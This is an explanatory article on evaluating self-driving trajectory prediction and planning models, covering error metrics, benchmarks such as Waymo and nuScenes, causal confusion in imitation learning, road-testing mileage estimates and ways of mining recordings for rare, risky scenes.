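# Testing Driving Prediction Models on Rare and Dangerous Scenarios

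## How driving prediction models work and how they are usually scored

Self-driving vehicles use a learned model to forecast where nearby road users (vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians) will be over the next few seconds. Another model, or a later part of the same one, chooses the vehicle's own path. Developers usually rank these models by their average error on recorded driving. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a low average can hide a bad failure in an emergency. Testers therefore also select or construct rare and dangerous situations to find out how a model responds and which parts of its input the response depends on.

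### From sensors to a path

A conventional self-driving system is a chain of modules. Perception turns camera images, radar returns and lidar points (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds, while localisation finds the vehicle's position on a map. A trajectory predictor uses the recent motion of those objects to forecast their likely paths. The planner uses these forecasts to choose the vehicle's path, and a controller converts that path into steering and braking. Errors in one module can affect the modules after it. If perception loses a cyclist behind a van for half a second, the predictor receives incomplete data, and the planner has to use the resulting forecast.

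An end-to-end planner merges these steps into one learned model that goes from sensor data to the vehicle's own path. Developers train the whole model together, so a mistake in the final path can change how the early layers process an image. Some of these models keep recognisable stages for detection and prediction, and others output little besides the path. With a separate predictor, a tester can look at the forecast for the cyclist and see that it was wrong, but may be unable to tell why an end-to-end planner produced a bad path.

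### What a trajectory predictor takes in and puts out

A driving prediction model observes road users for a short time and predicts their movement over a longer period. The *Motion Prediction* challenge run by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, sets a typical task. Given a map and one second of tracks, a model must predict the positions of up to eight road users for the next eight seconds.

A driving prediction model takes as input the past motion of the target (the road user whose path it predicts), the past motion of other road users, and a map. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in which each track gives an object's position, heading, dimensions and velocity ten times a second and flags moments when the sensors lost the object. The map represents lane centres and boundaries,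 road edges, stop signs, crosswalks and speed bumps as chains of points half a metre apart, and the dataset also includes the state of the traffic lights. Camera images are usually absent. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) notes that the most widely used prediction benchmarks provide tracks and maps instead of raw sensor data.

Ettinger and colleagues measured how much each input improved predictions by training a simple recurrent neural network several times with different inputs. For vehicles, with six predicted paths and an eight-second horizon, the average error was 2.63 m when the network had only the target's own history. Adding interactions with other road users reduced it to 1.67 m, adding the map instead reduced it to 1.54 m, and adding both reduced it to 1.36 m. Adding traffic lights as well reduced the error by only another 2 cm, although this does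 not mean that traffic lights are unimportant for driving. A baseline that simply continued each vehicle at its current velocity had an error of 11.0 m, but the comparison favors the network because it predicted six paths per vehicle and the baseline predicted only one.

A driver approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, and a model that can output only one path tends to predict a compromise between the two that nobody would drive. Predictors therefore output several paths, each with a weight that expresses the model's confidence in it. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) gives six as the usual number.

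Most early models made these forecasts for each road user separately. This can produce forecasts that are plausible individually but impossible together, such as two cars taking the same gap in traffic. Joint prediction forecasts the road users' movements together. On scenes with two interacting vehicles, Ettinger and colleagues found that joint training cut the eight-second error of their basic network from 4.16 m to 3.81 m.

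### The error measures

Let $y_t$ be the road user's actual position at time step $t$, and $\hat{y}^k_t$ the position on predicted path $k$, with $T$ time steps and $K$ paths. The average displacement error (ADE) of a path is its mean distance from the truth, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

$$\mathrm{ADE}_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}^k_t - y_t\rVert \qquad \mathrm{FDE}_k = \lVert \hat{y}^k_T - y_T\rVert$$

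With several paths, benchmarks score only the best of them:

$$\mathrm{minADE} = \min_k \mathrm{ADE}_k \qquad \mathrm{minFDE} = \min_k \mathrm{FDE}_k$$

Suppose a car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and its driver brakes hard. A predictor outputs two paths. In path A, with weight 0.9, the car continues at the same speed, and in path B, with weight 0.1, it brakes. Positions are in metres along the lane.

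| Time | Actual | Path A | Error of A | Path B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 | 10 | 2 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 s | 12 | 20 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 s | 13 | 30 | 17 | 14.5 | 1.5 |

Path A has an ADE of (2 + 8 + 17) / 3 = 9 m, and path B has an ADE of (0.5 + 1 + 1.5) / 3 = 1 m. So minADE is 1 m and minFDE is 1.5 m. These scores are good even though the model assigned 90% of its confidence to path A, in which the car doesn't brake, because neither measure uses the confidence weights. The confidence-weighted ADE, one of the measures in Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction* benchmark, does use them, and here it is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 m.

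The miss rate replaces distance with a yes-or-no question: did any predicted path end close enough to the truth? Over $N$ road users, with $W(y_{n,T})$ an area around the true endpoint of road user $n$,

$$\mathrm{MR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}^k_{n,T}\notin W(y_{n,T})\ \text{for every } k\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The benchmark Argoverse 2 uses a circle of 2 m radius, so the braking car above would count as a hit. Waymo uses a rectangle aligned with the road user's heading and scales it by initial speed: half size below 1.4 m/s, full size above 11 m/s.

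Negative log-likelihood (NLL) does take the weights into account. It requires a predictor that spreads probability around each path instead of drawing a bare line. Writing $\pi_k$ for the weight of path $k$ and $p_k(y_t)$ for the probability density it assigns to the position the road user actually reached, Knoche and colleagues give a form equivalent to this, for one road user:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_k(y_t)$$

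A lower NLL is better. If each path in the example has a spread of about 2 m, path A contributes almost nothing to the sum because the car ended up so far from it. Swapping the two weights would then lower the NLL by log 9, or about 2.2, and leave minADE unchanged.

Waymo ranks entries to its challenge mainly by soft mAP, with the miss rate as a secondary measure. Soft mAP is a form of mean average precision, which measures how well the confidence weights separate hits from misses. The calculation sorts road users into eight groups by the shape of their true path, such as straight, left turn and stationary, and averages across the groups so that a few U-turns count as much as many straight drives. When several predicted paths hit, only the most confident one counts.

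How a prediction model ranks can depend on the measure used. Knoche and colleagues took a single trained model and selected six paths from the same underlying forecast in two ways. When they spread the paths out to cover many possible endpoints, the model scored 0.502 on soft mAP, where higher is better, with a minFDE of 1.33 m. When they placed the paths to minimise distance, its minFDE improved to 1.03 m, the best in the comparison, but its soft mAP fell to 0.165, the worst.

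### A standard benchmark run

A benchmark's makers divide a collection of recorded scenes into a training set and a test set, in the simplest case at random. Developers fit the model on the training set, then give it the opening seconds of each test scene, compare its predicted paths with what the road users did next, and average the errors into one score. Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* that this method assumes training and test scenes are independent samples from the same distribution. Real deployment seldom meets this assumption. When the kinds of scene differ between training and use, researchers call it distribution shift. Yandex Research deliberately built such a shift into its benchmark by removing all rain and snow from the ordinary data and testing on wet-weather scenes and on other cities.

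The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds about 104,000 recordings of 20 seconds each, 574 hours in all, from six American cities. Ettinger and colleagues cut these into 9.1-second scenes and split them 70/15/15 into sets for training, validation (checking a model during development) and testing. Waymo withholds the future part of each test scene, and entrants can upload their predictions at most three times in 30 days. The leaderboard averages soft mAP over three time horizons and over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

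Waymo built this dataset by searching a far larger archive for interactions such as merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and close passes, and it favoured targets that do not drive straight on at constant speed. The dataset is therefore not a plain sample of traffic. It is not a collection of near-crashes either, because a merge counts as an interaction even when both drivers handle it smoothly. The tracks are also cleaner than those available to a vehicle on the road, because Waymo produced them afterwards with software that could use the whole recording, including what happened after each moment.

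nuScenes is much smaller, and it includes the sensor data. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, drove two cars around Boston and Singapore, each with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, and picked 1,000 interesting scenes of 20 seconds by hand. The selection includes jaywalkers, construction sites and rare objects such as ambulances. About 19 per cent of the labelled frames show rain and 12 per cent night, and the training, validation and test sets share the same mix of country, rain and darkness. The original release scored detection and tracking only; prediction came later, with a six-second horizon. Because a model can start from the images themselves, nuScenes also suits end-to-end planners, and *OmniScene* (2025) describes it as a standard benchmark for perception, prediction and planning alike.

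An open-loop test compares a model's outputs with a recording, so the outputs don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle acts on the model's output, usually in a simulator, and the scene continues from there. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, criticise prediction benchmarks for staying open-loop and assuming perfect perception. They argue that a more accurate predictor does not necessarily improve the whole system.

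### Scenarios, rare and dangerous

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has standardized much of the vocabulary of scenario testing. *Road vehicles* (2022), ISO standard 34501, defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes, usually including the automated vehicle and its interactions as it carries out the driving task. A scene is a snapshot of everything present at one moment. In ISO's example, a pedestrian steps into the street as the vehicle approaches at a set speed. The vehicle should brake to a stop and wait, and the pedestrian's arrival at the far side can trigger what happens next.

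A recorded benchmark clip also fits this definition, but it has no pass and fail criteria. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), standard 34505, describes how to turn a scenario into a test case by adding such criteria, among other things. An average error of 1.3 m is not enough to judge a prediction, because it could result from a harmless misjudgement of speed or from forecasting a car in the wrong lane.

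The same standard keeps rarity apart from danger. Exposure is the probability that a scenario occurs, which testers can estimate from its frequency in real driving. Criticality reflects the number and weight of its risk factors, and a risk factor, according to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022) on safety evaluation (number 34502), is a condition that makes harm more probable or more severe. A scenario is dangerous, in the sense that matters for prediction, if a wrong forecast or a late response could lead to a collision. All four combinations occur:

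| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| **Not dangerous** | Following a car through a slow traffic jam in fine weather | Passing an ambulance parked on the far side of a wide street |
| **Dangerous** | Turning across oncoming traffic at a busy junction | A tree falling into the lane just ahead |

People often group rare scenarios and dangerous ones together as "edge cases". A filter for unusual scenes would find an ambulance but miss a risky turn, because any large recording contains thousands of similar turns, nearly all of which end safely.

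One common measure of danger is time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would meet if both kept their present speed and direction. For a vehicle at speed $v$ closing on a slower one ahead at speed $v_{\text{lead}}$, with a gap $d$ between them,

$$\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{d}{v - v_{\text{lead}}}$$

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their current speeds. For a car travelling at 15 m/s, 20 m behind a car travelling at 5 m/s, it is two seconds. ISO suggests combining the expected TTC with the expected relative speed at impact, because a collision at walking pace and one at 60 km/h can have the same TTC. The measure is limited by its assumption of constant speed, since two cars travelling nose to tail at equal speeds have no finite TTC until the one in front brakes.

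### What a prediction depends on

In that last situation the front car's braking is the critical feature, the part of the input that should change the prediction. A spurious feature goes along with the right answer in the training data without causing it. In rush-hour recordings, for instance, traffic on both sides of a central barrier often slows at the same time. A predictor could learn to forecast braking in its own lane partly from brakes going on across the barrier, and its average error on more rush-hour recordings would give little sign of this. (Hagenus and colleagues use "spurious" more loosely, and include sensor noise.)

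Reliance is how much a model's output changes when someone removes or alters a feature. If deleting the cars beyond the barrier moves the forecast for the car ahead by several metres, the model relies on those cars. Ettinger and colleagues trained a new network for each set of inputs. Their comparison showed that maps and neighbours carry useful information on average, but not how much one finished model relies on a particular car. Measuring that requires changing the model's input, either one feature at a time or, as with Shapley values, by averaging a feature's effect over all combinations of the others.

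## Why average scores can hide what a model depends on

Dangerous scenes are usually too few to change a model's average error much. In ordinary scenes, a model that ignores a critical feature often makes the same prediction as one that uses it. Relying on a spurious feature can even improve the average score if that feature correlates with the correct prediction in the test data.

### Dilution

Suppose model A has an error of 1.0 m in every scene. Model B has an error of 0.98 m in 99% of scenes and 2.9 m in the other 1%, which are the dangerous ones. B's average error is

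$$0.99 \times 0.98 + 0.01 \times 2.9 = 0.9992\ \text{m}$$

so B ranks first, by less than a millimetre, although its error is nearly three times A's in the dangerous scenes.

The rarer the dangerous scenes, the worse B can be in them. If they make up a share $p$ of the test set, and B is better than A by $g$ metres in ordinary scenes and worse by $h$ metres in dangerous ones, then B has the lower average whenever

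$$h < g\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If B is 2 cm more accurate in ordinary scenes and 1% of scenes are dangerous, B can be up to 1.98 m worse in the dangerous scenes without having a worse average. If only 0.1% are dangerous, it can be almost 20 m worse. The same arithmetic applies to training, since developers usually fit a model by minimising an average over the training scenes.

Counting large errors as well as reporting the average partly addresses this problem. For pedestrian forecasts, *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) reports how many samples exceed a set error, and by how much, alongside the usual means. With a tolerance of 2 m, model A would have no large errors, while model B would have them in 1% of scenes. But the size of an error in metres doesn't show whether it is dangerous. A forecast 2.5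 m too far along an empty lane would exceed the tolerance, while a forecast that places a pedestrian a metre short of the vehicle's path would not, even if the pedestrian steps into the path.

Average scores can mislead even when every scene in the test is difficult, because an error of the same size can take a car towards an obstacle or away from it. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, compared the paths of three planners with an expert driver's path in 151 hard scenes from a Waymo dataset for end-to-end driving. Human annotators judged whether each departure from the expert's path introduced a new danger, and a set of AI agents classified the dangers before a final human review. The planner with the lowest displacement error over five seconds (2.44 m) added a danger in 65% of scenes, compared with 51% for the planner with the highest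 error (2.62 m).

The reversal involves only three planners, whose errors differ by just 18 cm, and one of them is the researchers' own reconstruction of a published system. The annotators also had instructions to flag every plausible risk, so 65% is not a crash rate. Larger displacements went with more dangers within a single planner's outputs, but the relationship weakened when Sun and colleagues compared planners with one another, as a leaderboard does.

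Trajectory predictors can also rank differently on accuracy and safety measures. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, trained five predictors on about 45,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. On a random test split, the most accurate predictor, Wayformer, had a minFDE of 2.3 m. A deliberately simple predictor, which received no map or information about other road users, had a minFDE of 10.7 m. Yet the simple predictor's path came within 25 cm of another road user's recorded path in 4.6% of scenarios, compared with 6.1% for Wayformer. This lower rate doesn't make the simple predictor safer, since a badly wrong path may lead into empty space, but it does show that neither measure can replace the other.

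The choice of test scenes also mattered. With the random split, average displacement errors on the test scenes were within 1% of those on the validation scenes. When Navarro and colleagues instead held out the 15% of scenarios they scored as most relevant to safety, minFDE rose by 11% and predicted collisions by 26%. The held-out scenes were both harder and less familiar to the models, so the results don't show how much each factor contributed. The team also trained each model only once per split, so the effect of chance in training is unknown.

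### Two explanations that fit the same recording

Averaging can dilute a failure only if the failure appears somewhere in the data, even if in just 1% of it. Often the data contain almost nothing that would reveal a failure. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) points out that on a highway where everyone moves steadily, a predictor only has to extend past motion accurately. The paper also found that displacement error was a poor guide to driving quality in simulation.

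A car follows another at 15 m/s with a gap of 20 m. A motion-only predictor extrapolates only from the follower's past motion. A lead-aware predictor uses the motion of the car in front and predicts that the follower will copy its braking after a reaction time of 1 s. In steady traffic, both predict that the follower will travel 45 m in the next 3 s, and both are right. Recordings of steady traffic therefore cannot show which kind of predictor a developer has trained, however many are used.

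Now let the lead car brake at 6 m/s², starting at the last observed moment, and suppose the input shows that braking. While both cars are moving and the follower holds its speed, the gap after $t$ seconds is $20 - 3t^2$ metres. The lead car stops after 2.5 s with 1.25 m of the gap left, and the motion-only predictor drives the follower into it after about 2.6 s. By 3 s the predicted position is more than 6 m past the lead car's rear bumper, which is physically impossible. The lead-aware predictor gives

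$$15 \times 3 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 \times (3-1)^2 = 33\ \text{m}$$

and the follower later stops 5 m short of the lead car.

One such test distinguishes the two predictors. Repeating it with different amounts of braking produces a response curve, which shows how the model's output changes with one physical quantity. All distances in the table are measured from the follower's front bumper at the last observed moment.

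| Lead car's braking | Lead car's rear after 3 s | Motion-only prediction | Lead-aware prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 65 m | 45 m | 45 m |
| 2 m/s² | 56 m | 45 m | 41 m |
| 4 m/s² | 47 m | 45 m | 37 m |
| 6 m/s² | 38.75 m | 45 m | 33 m |

Probing a model's dynamics means changing speed, distance or braking in steps and recording how the prediction changes. A flat curve means that the prediction doesn't depend on the lead car's braking over that range. The lead-aware curve falls by 2 m for every extra 1 m/s² of braking. A real network's curve might be less regular, such as flat below 4 m/s² with a sudden jump above it. The table also shows that a tester who tried only gentle braking would see no collision, because the motion-only prediction stays clear of the lead car for the full 3 s at braking up to about 4.4 m/s².

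A point on the curve can still have two explanations. A predictor that forecasts immediate braking by the follower, at only 2.7 m/s², also gives 33 m after 3 s. After 2 s, however, it gives 24.7 m, while the lead-aware predictor gives 27 m. Testers therefore need the whole predicted path, not just its endpoint.

Varying the gap exposes a fault in the lead-aware predictor too. With the lead car braking at 6 m/s², it predicts 33 m whatever the gap. Drivers have reason to brake harder for a close car than for a distant one. For a driver who reacts after 1 s, the least constant braking that avoids contact is

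$$a = \frac{15^2}{2\,(d + 3.75)}$$

where $d$ is the gap in metres. That is 8.2 m/s² at 10 m, 4.7 m/s² at 20 m and 1.3 m/s² at 80 m, and the matching distances after 3 s are 28.8 m, 35.5 m and 42.3 m. So at a gap of 20 m, 33 m and 35.5 m are both reasonable answers, and at 10 m the lead-aware predictor also runs the follower into the lead car. That forecast might even be correct, because drivers who follow that closely do crash. A constructed scenario often has a range of acceptable answers where a recording has exactly one.

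Recordings of hard braking only partly separate a predictor that uses the lead car's motion from one that just extends the follower's own. Their forecasts differ most in the second or so after the lead car brakes and before the follower responds. If the observed history ends a second later, it already shows the follower slowing down, and a predictor can do quite well by extending that slowing without using the lead car's motion. Tests that systematically vary the surroundings can find this kind of weakness. *Beyond ADE and FDE* (2025) tested predictors across different maps, densities and arrangements of road users, measured how the closeness of neighbours affected the forecast, and found failures in particular kinds of scene that average errors had not exposed.

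### Causal confusion

Recordings of steady traffic fail to favour the better predictor, and in other cases recordings can even favour the worse one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studied models that learn to drive by copying an expert. Such a model must output what the expert did, given what the expert saw.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of an imagined car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One model is trained on images of the road and dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard masked. In the recordings, the light is on whenever the expert is already braking, so the first model can match the expert closely by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so this model fails to brake for a pedestrian. The masked model drives better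 despite having less information, because it has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

The difference is between seeing a feature and setting it. Let $Y$ be the event that the expert brakes and $S$ the state of the light. $P(Y \mid S)$ is the probability of braking in moments when the light happens to be in that state. $P(Y \mid do(S))$ is the probability of braking if someone switches the light to that state from outside and leaves everything else alone. If $Z$ covers everything that influences both, the two are

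$$P(Y\mid S)=\sum_z P(Y\mid S,z)\,P(z\mid S)$$

$$P(Y\mid do(S))=\sum_z P(Y\mid S,z)\,P(z)$$

and they differ only in the weights on $z$. Here $Z$ is whether the expert was braking a moment earlier. Suppose the expert brakes in 10% of video frames, that braking continues into the next frame 91% of the time, and that it starts in 1% of the other frames. If the light shows whether the expert was braking in the previous frame, then $P(Y \mid S{=}\text{on})$ is 0.91. But the expert pays no attention to the light, so if an experimenter switched it on at random,

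$$P(Y \mid do(S{=}\text{on})) = 0.1 \times 0.91 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.10$$

which is simply the expert's usual rate of braking.

A model scores well on a standard benchmark by fitting $P(Y \mid S)$ on recordings where the light and the earlier braking always occur together. De Haan and colleagues argue that a model needs $P(Y \mid do(S))$ to keep working after a distribution shift, and they prove, under mild assumptions, that it must have the correct causal structure to get this right. The recordings alone aren't enough to determine $P(Y \mid do(S))$, because no frame shows the light on without earlier braking.

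A tester can easily change one feature of a model's input while holding the rest fixed, because the model is software. This directly measures how much the model relies on that feature. Finding out what a human driver would do in the changed scene is harder, and requires an experiment, a physical rule or somebody's judgement. A tester can therefore show that a model relies on a parked car without knowing whether it should.

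De Haan and colleagues also produced the effect in simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, they trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations, but added a small number to one network's screen showing the previous action. That network had lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored worse when it played. This is fairly clean evidence because the added number was the only difference.

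Their driving evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), described in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. The team trained models on 2.5 million frames from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with the game's own navigation system as the expert. Each model received a forward view and an overhead view of nearby road users, and some also received the car's own past path, drawn on the overhead view. The team tried overhead views that turned with the car and ones that kept north at the top. They scored the models on withheld recordings, then let them drive ten runs of about ten minutes at each of eight new locations.

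| Overhead view | Past path included | Error on withheld recordings | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

The recording error is a negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions. Access to the past path lowered this error for both views, but collisions roughly doubled in one case and nearly tripled in the other, so a developer who chose a model by its score on recordings would have chosen the one that crashed more. The spreads are wide, but collisions increased in both comparisons.

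The cause is less certain. Wang, Devin and colleagues attribute it to overfitting to the situations the expert encountered. De Haan and colleagues attribute it to causal confusion: the past path shows what the expert was just doing, and experts usually keep doing it. Both explanations could be true, and the table is consistent with either. A direct test would keep the road and the other road users the same, change only the drawn past path, and measure how much the chosen action changed.

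A related failure is that the car stops and never starts again. In recorded driving, a stopped car is usually still stopped a moment later, so a model can learn to keep the car stopped just because it is already stopped. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, addressed this in the CARLA driving simulator by letting only 2 of 128 learned variables determine the car's speed. They report over 75% fewer of these stalls and over 30% fewer collisions than earlier methods. However, they chose the two variables by checking whether each one's past values helped to forecast speed, and that check identifies true causes only if the data include every relevant influence.

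Driving data seldom do. A driver may hear a siren that the log doesn't contain, and a gust of wind can affect both a car's recorded path and the steering that follows. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, show that ordinary imitation then learns a biased rule. If $h$ is the recorded history, $a$ the recorded action, $\pi(h)$ the best available imitation of the expert and $u$ the hidden disturbance, the model fits

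$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid h] = \pi(h) + \mathbb{E}[u \mid h]$$

and the last term is not zero when the history carries traces of the disturbance. More recordings of the same kind only estimate the biased sum more precisely.

Past motion is still useful, because a car's speed helps determine where it will be next, and de Haan and colleagues say that driving histories contain valuable information. Developers therefore need not withhold past motion from every model. The dashboard-light problem is more serious for planners than for trajectory predictors, because a planner's own actions create its later inputs. End-to-end planners that receive the car's current speed raise the same suspicion. Predictors face the problem mostly through distribution shift, when a pattern such as simultaneous braking on both sides of a barrier no longer holds.

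### Waiting for rare events on the road

Road testing avoids some of these problems, since real traffic responds to the car and sooner or later produces every kind of emergency. The difficulty is how long that takes. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, calculated the distance for fully autonomous vehicles. If the chance of a failure in any mile is $F$, the chance of $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. To show with confidence $C$ that the failure rate is no higher than $F$, a fleet must drive

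$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

miles without a failure. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and at 95% confidence the formula gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years, without a single death.

Real vehicles will have failures, and then the distances are much longer. Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Commoner events need far less driving:

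| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To match the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Fleets have grown since then. The Drive, an American car website, described a study of about 50 million autonomous miles in which Waymo vehicles had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. That distance can support conclusions about crashes, but it is less than a fifth of the lowest figure for conclusions about deaths. These calculations are also based on a vehicle that does not change. Replacing the prediction model somewhat changes how the vehicle drives, and Kalra and Paddock note that verifying a change in performance takes many millions more miles.

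Rare events cause trouble in training as well. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, define the curse as the combination of very rare dangerous events and a very large number of variables, such as weather, road layout and behaviour, so that most data say almost nothing about the events of interest. A network learns by estimating, from a batch of examples, which way to adjust its parameters. If dangerous events have probability $P(B)$, their rarity is

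$$r = -\log_{10} P(B)$$

Liu and Feng compare the ordinary estimate with one that sets the contribution of every non-dangerous example to zero. They prove that the ordinary estimate's variance is at least $10^r$ times as large, which means at least a million times as large for events that make up one example in a million ($r = 6$).

The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average to the adjustment. This assumption suits a model used only to create dangerous situations, which is the intended application. It suits a trajectory predictor less well, because a predictor learns a good deal about how cars move from ordinary driving. The broader problem still applies, and it gets worse as a system becomes safer, because the system then produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

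Testers can construct rare scenarios instead of waiting for them to occur, and both pairs of researchers recommend looking beyond ordinary road testing. Liu and Feng add that rarity also makes good scenarios hard to generate. They write that many existing methods can handle only short segments with a few moving objects. Producing a believable sequence of small mistakes by several road users is much harder than simply making one car brake hard.

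### What a benchmark can do that a scenario set cannot

Testers can estimate typical performance from a representative sample of driving, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. If errors have a standard deviation of 1 m across scenes, 10,000 independent scenes give an average accurate to within about 2 cm at 95% confidence. A constructed set of any size can't provide this estimate, because its average depends on which scenes the testers chose. The motion-only predictor above would fail every test with braking at 6 m/s² and pass every test at 2 m/s², so testers could get almost any failure rate by changing the mix.

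The two kinds of evidence fit together in the overall failure rate,

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_i P(\text{scenario}_i)\,P(\text{failure}\mid \text{scenario}_i)$$

Constructed tests can estimate how often a model fails in a scenario, but only for the versions that the testers tried. Estimating how often the scenario occurs requires representative driving data. A model that fails in half of all hard-braking tests could be a serious hazard or a minor one, depending on how often the car ahead brakes that hard. A benchmark can show this frequency only for the kind of driving it samples, and Waymo's sample leans towards interactions between road users.

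| | Standard benchmark | Scenario test |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Recorded scenes, ideally in proportion to how often they occur | Scenes that testers select or construct because they are rare, dangerous or informative |
| Question asked | How accurate is the model on typical driving? | How does the model respond to this situation, and which features does the response depend on? |
| Reference answer | What the road user did in the recording | A safe range, a physical limit, a human judgement or the model's own output before the change |
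| Score | Average displacement error, miss rate or a similar summary | Pass or fail, a collision, the change in output or a response curve |
| Conclusion permitted | Expected accuracy on driving like the sample, but not the reasons for it | Behaviour and reliance under the tested conditions, but not how often failures will occur on the road |

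## Tests on rare and risky scenes taken from recorded driving

Testers can look for rare and dangerous scenes in existing recordings. They score every scene, for example by how close it came to a collision, and withhold the highest-scoring ones. They train a trajectory predictor on the rest, then compare its error on the withheld scenes with its error on ordinary scenes it wasn't trained on. Because the recordings show real road users, unrealistic simulated behavior can't explain a failure.

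Finding rare and risky scenes takes a great deal of driving. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes how an automatic filter picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the recorded distance, for Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the recorded distance, so a tester who skips the review may end up with mostly ordinary scenes.

### Sorting scenes by type of movement

An early approach sorted recorded paths into categories. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues, 2022) used eleven tags to label paths in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, such as straight, stopping and "very late" (the sensors first detected the road user 0.1 s before the forecast). It compared a constant-velocity model, a recurrent neural network (LSTM) and MotionCNN, which had come third in Waymo's prediction challenge. The table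 gives average errors (minADE) for vehicles, in metres.

| Predictor | Challenge targets | All other vehicles | Stationary vehicles | Detected very late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 3.89 | 0.64 | 0 | 1.32 |
| LSTM | 2.03 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 1.45 |
| MotionCNN | 1.48 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 2.75 |

The challenge targets are the roughly 7% of road users whose paths Waymo asks entrants to predict. MotionCNN was the best predictor for them and the worst for all other road users, even though it had six attempts per vehicle and the other models had one. Its developers had trained it only on challenge targets, about 0.1% of which stand still throughout, compared with 53% of road users in the whole dataset. The LSTM had learned from all road users. Because of this difference in training, the table doesn't show which design is better, but it does show that a highly ranked model can fail on ordinary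 cases such as parked cars.

A low error within a category can also be misleading. For vehicles that start moving, the constant-velocity model had the lowest error, 0.82 m, although it always forecasts that a stationary vehicle will stay still. If a vehicle waits for most of the eight seconds before pulling away, that forecast produces only a small error.

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues reported errors by category but withheld no category from training. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) removes left turns, right turns and high speeds from the Argoverse training data, then uses them to test whether a detector can recognise unfamiliar movements.

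### Scoring risk, including crashes that drivers avoided

A left turn can be safe or dangerous, so categories of movement are a poor way to find danger. Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *SafeShift*, instead computed a risk score for each of about 170,000 Waymo scenes. The score combines features of one road user, such as acceleration and speeding, with features of pairs, such as time to collision and the braking needed to avoid a crash. For road user $i$,

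$$R_i = \sum_a w_a \max_t v_a^{(i)}(t) + \sum_{j\neq i}\sum_b w_b \max_t v_b^{(i,j)}(t)$$

where $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the single and paired features, scaled so that larger values mean more risk, and the $w$ are fixed weights from an earlier framework. The scene's score adds up the $R_i$, with more weight for road users close to those the model must predict, and adjusts the total for the number of road users present.

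This formula misses dangers that a driver deals with early. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is 60 m from a stationary queue, and the driver brakes gently at 2 m/s². The car stops 3.75 m short, and its time to collision never falls below 1.9 s. If the driver had been looking at a phone and had not braked, the car would have hit the queue after 4 s. Stoler and colleagues therefore calculated a second score for each road user, in which it continues along its lane at constant speed while the others move as recorded. They used the higher of the two scores.

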